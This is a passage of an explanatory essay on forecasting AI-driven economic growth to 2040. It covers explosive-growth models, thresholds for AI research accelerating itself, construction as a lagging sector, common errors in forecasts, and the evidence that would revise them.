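For a forecast to 2040, whether growth would eventually explode matters much less than how fast machines take over new tasks in the next two decades. In the paper, the time until growth explodes is approximately 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth). With Φ at 1.3 and growth starting at 2 percent, that is about 170 years. In the computing case it is 23 years, or about 40 with weak links.

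Construction's weak productivity gains are no reason to lower the 2.5 percent case. Jones and Tonetti fitted that case to American business as a whole, which includes construction and every other sector that lagged. The weak gains are a better argument against the computing case, since building sites seem unlikely to improve as fast as microchips without robots.

### When AI does the research

Models of explosive growth usually rely on AI that automates research as well as production. *GATE* (2025) links the computing power available for AI to the share of tasks AI can do, and then to investment and growth. It includes the costs of adjusting to rapid change, so automation takes time even in this model.

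The economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can eventually replace people in all the work that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds a distinction between mental and physical tasks. In its example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, machines in this example can take over all mental work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92.

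The 92-year estimate depends heavily on rough inputs. If computing power doubled every year, the wait would be 27 years, and better robot software could shorten it further. If some physical work can never be automated at any price, the wait would be endless.

A narrower question is whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds up two feedback effects. Better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement by 0.5 percent through the first effect and 0.4 percent through the second, the total is 0.9 percent, and progress fades unless someone adds researchers or computers. If the total were 1.1 percent, progress would accelerate without those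 additions.

By one estimate, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research sustains itself if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities makes that research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been around 9 percent. It has been rising recently, so a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future cannot be ruled out.

Tadepalli reaches a similar position with a different argument. For AI research to accelerate by itself, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task and to do each one with less computing, and neither improvement can make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli finds that the first is probably happening fast enough. The second is borderline, with an estimated return of 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) against a threshold of 1. In simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, AI research never accelerates by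 itself, while with the fastest fifth it does so 85 percent of the time.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, corrects a common inference from such models by pointing out that progress can be faster than exponential without ever approaching infinity at a fixed date. It can do so only if each round of improvement takes less time than the last. For example, an endless series of rounds lasting six months, three months, six weeks and so on would fit into a single year. If every round takes at least a month, progress can't approach infinity at a fixed date, however large each improvement is. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can't shorten the rounds any more.

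None of these results converts directly into GDP. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. But they call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Objections to weak-link forecasts

Coey's objection that firms would aim their research at whatever holds them back becomes stronger over time in the worked example. A 1 percent improvement in the slow group adds 0.6 percent to output today but 0.78 percent after 20 years, because the slow group makes up a larger share of spending by then.

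The construction record counts against this objection. Building work became about 2.7 times as expensive relative to other things between 1970 and 2020, which should have attracted inventors. Construction's share of patents fell anyway, and listed construction companies spent almost nothing on research. High prices were not enough to attract research when firms were small, sites varied and rules limited what firms could sell. But the record is weaker evidence about research done outside the construction industry, because builders had to pay for their own research, while AI and robotics companies can spread the cost of a general-purpose machine over many industries.

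Construction's history provides almost no evidence on Coey's second objection, that digital workers would relieve the shortage of human ones, because CAD and BIM never did a whole job. The objection is strong for estimating or drafting, but weak for hanging plasterboard until digital workers have capable robot bodies. Bayesian Investor expects that around 2030 and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's computing case. Most of the disagreement is about when capable robots will arrive, which the history of drawing software cannot settle.

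Coey also doubts that the relationships in the model will stay fixed. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas get harder to find at the rate economists have measured in the past. If AI made it easier to build on earlier work, raising the parameter that describes this from −2 to −1, Φ in the historical case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then accelerate without limit, although by the same approximation it would take more than a century to explode. Construction provides no evidence on this, because the industry does so little research.

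AI research could also accelerate while the wider economy lags. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI software, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly without much effect on broad ones. In the worked example, if a burst of narrow progress doubled the fast group's growth from 10 to 20 percent, output after 20 years would be 2.71 instead of 2.06, but its growth by then would be back below 3 percent.

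Construction shows how an economy can lag behind its best software, but it helps predict whether AI research will accelerate only insofar as that research depends on buildings and power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of electricity or capital could slow the growth of computing, on which better algorithms have so far depended.

### Common errors

Forecasters often confuse barriers that delay a gain with barriers that prevent it permanently. In the worked example, a five-year delay leaves output after 20 years about 5 percent below the central case. If the gains never came and growth stayed at 2 percent, output would be 28 percent below it. The model building code eventually added rules for tall timber buildings, though this took more than a decade. Most of the barriers that construction firms face also delay gains rather than prevent them, and a forecaster who treats one as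 permanent should be able to explain why nobody could ever remove it.

Another error is to count one barrier twice. Suppose a forecaster starts with the extreme scenario, where the formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, and concludes that licensed professionals must check AI's work. Cutting adoption from 60 to 40 percent for that reason lowers the gain to 9.6 percent. If the forecaster also cuts the share of tasks AI could affect from 50 to 30 percent for the same reason, the gain falls to 5.8 percent.

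The same mistake is easy to make with construction's drag on growth. The industry's stagnation cost the American economy roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year, but the historical trend of 2 percent already includes that loss. Subtracting it from a forecast that starts at 2 percent counts it again. Lists of conditions have a similar trap. Moll and Imas name five things that must all hold for double-digit growth:

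- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on whatever AI automates
- buyers for the output and firms willing to invest
- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value
- explosive technological progress from automated research

Multiplying the chances of the five conditions understates the likelihood of double-digit growth, because the conditions can fail together. A job too messy to automate, for example, would make both the first and the second fail. If each condition had an independent 60 percent chance, all five would hold only about 8 percent of the time.

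The third common problem is out-of-date evidence about AI. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that checking AI's work will take up much of the time it saves. He supports this with a study in which an AI assistant made customer support staff 14 percent more productive, and a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. His argument fits architects and engineers well, but the numbers come from earlier generations of AI.

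Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, of the longest software and research tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate. The time a skilled person would need for these tasks has doubled every four to seven months, a rate that amounts to between 11-fold and 64-fold growth in two years. A forecaster should use old trials to learn which kinds of work are hard to check, and recent ones to learn how much time AI saves.

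### Evidence that would change the forecast

Each input has its own evidence, and total GDP figures will be among the last to help. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, so weak productivity growth today is compatible with any of them. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in American productivity probably has older causes.

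| Input | Evidence for a higher forecast | Evidence for a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | AI does well over 12% of the economy's work by 2030 | It does about 4% |
| Gain per task | Whole jobs take far fewer hours, including checking | Time saved on drafts goes into review |
| Slow group's growth | One worker can supervise many robots on ordinary sites | Robots still need one supervisor each |
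| σ | Spending on cheaper services holds steady or rises | It falls almost as fast as their prices |
| AI research | The 9% return passes 15% and stays there | It levels off as computing becomes scarce |

A forecaster should change only the input that the new evidence concerns. For example, evidence that architects' fees have halved is a reason to raise the estimated gain per task in design, but not to expect faster work on site.

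Moll and Imas have bet money that annual growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent through 2033. The extreme scenario would bring them close to losing by 2030. But they would still win if growth were 7 percent a year, which would double the economy in about a decade, so a win would not show that AI had done little for growth.
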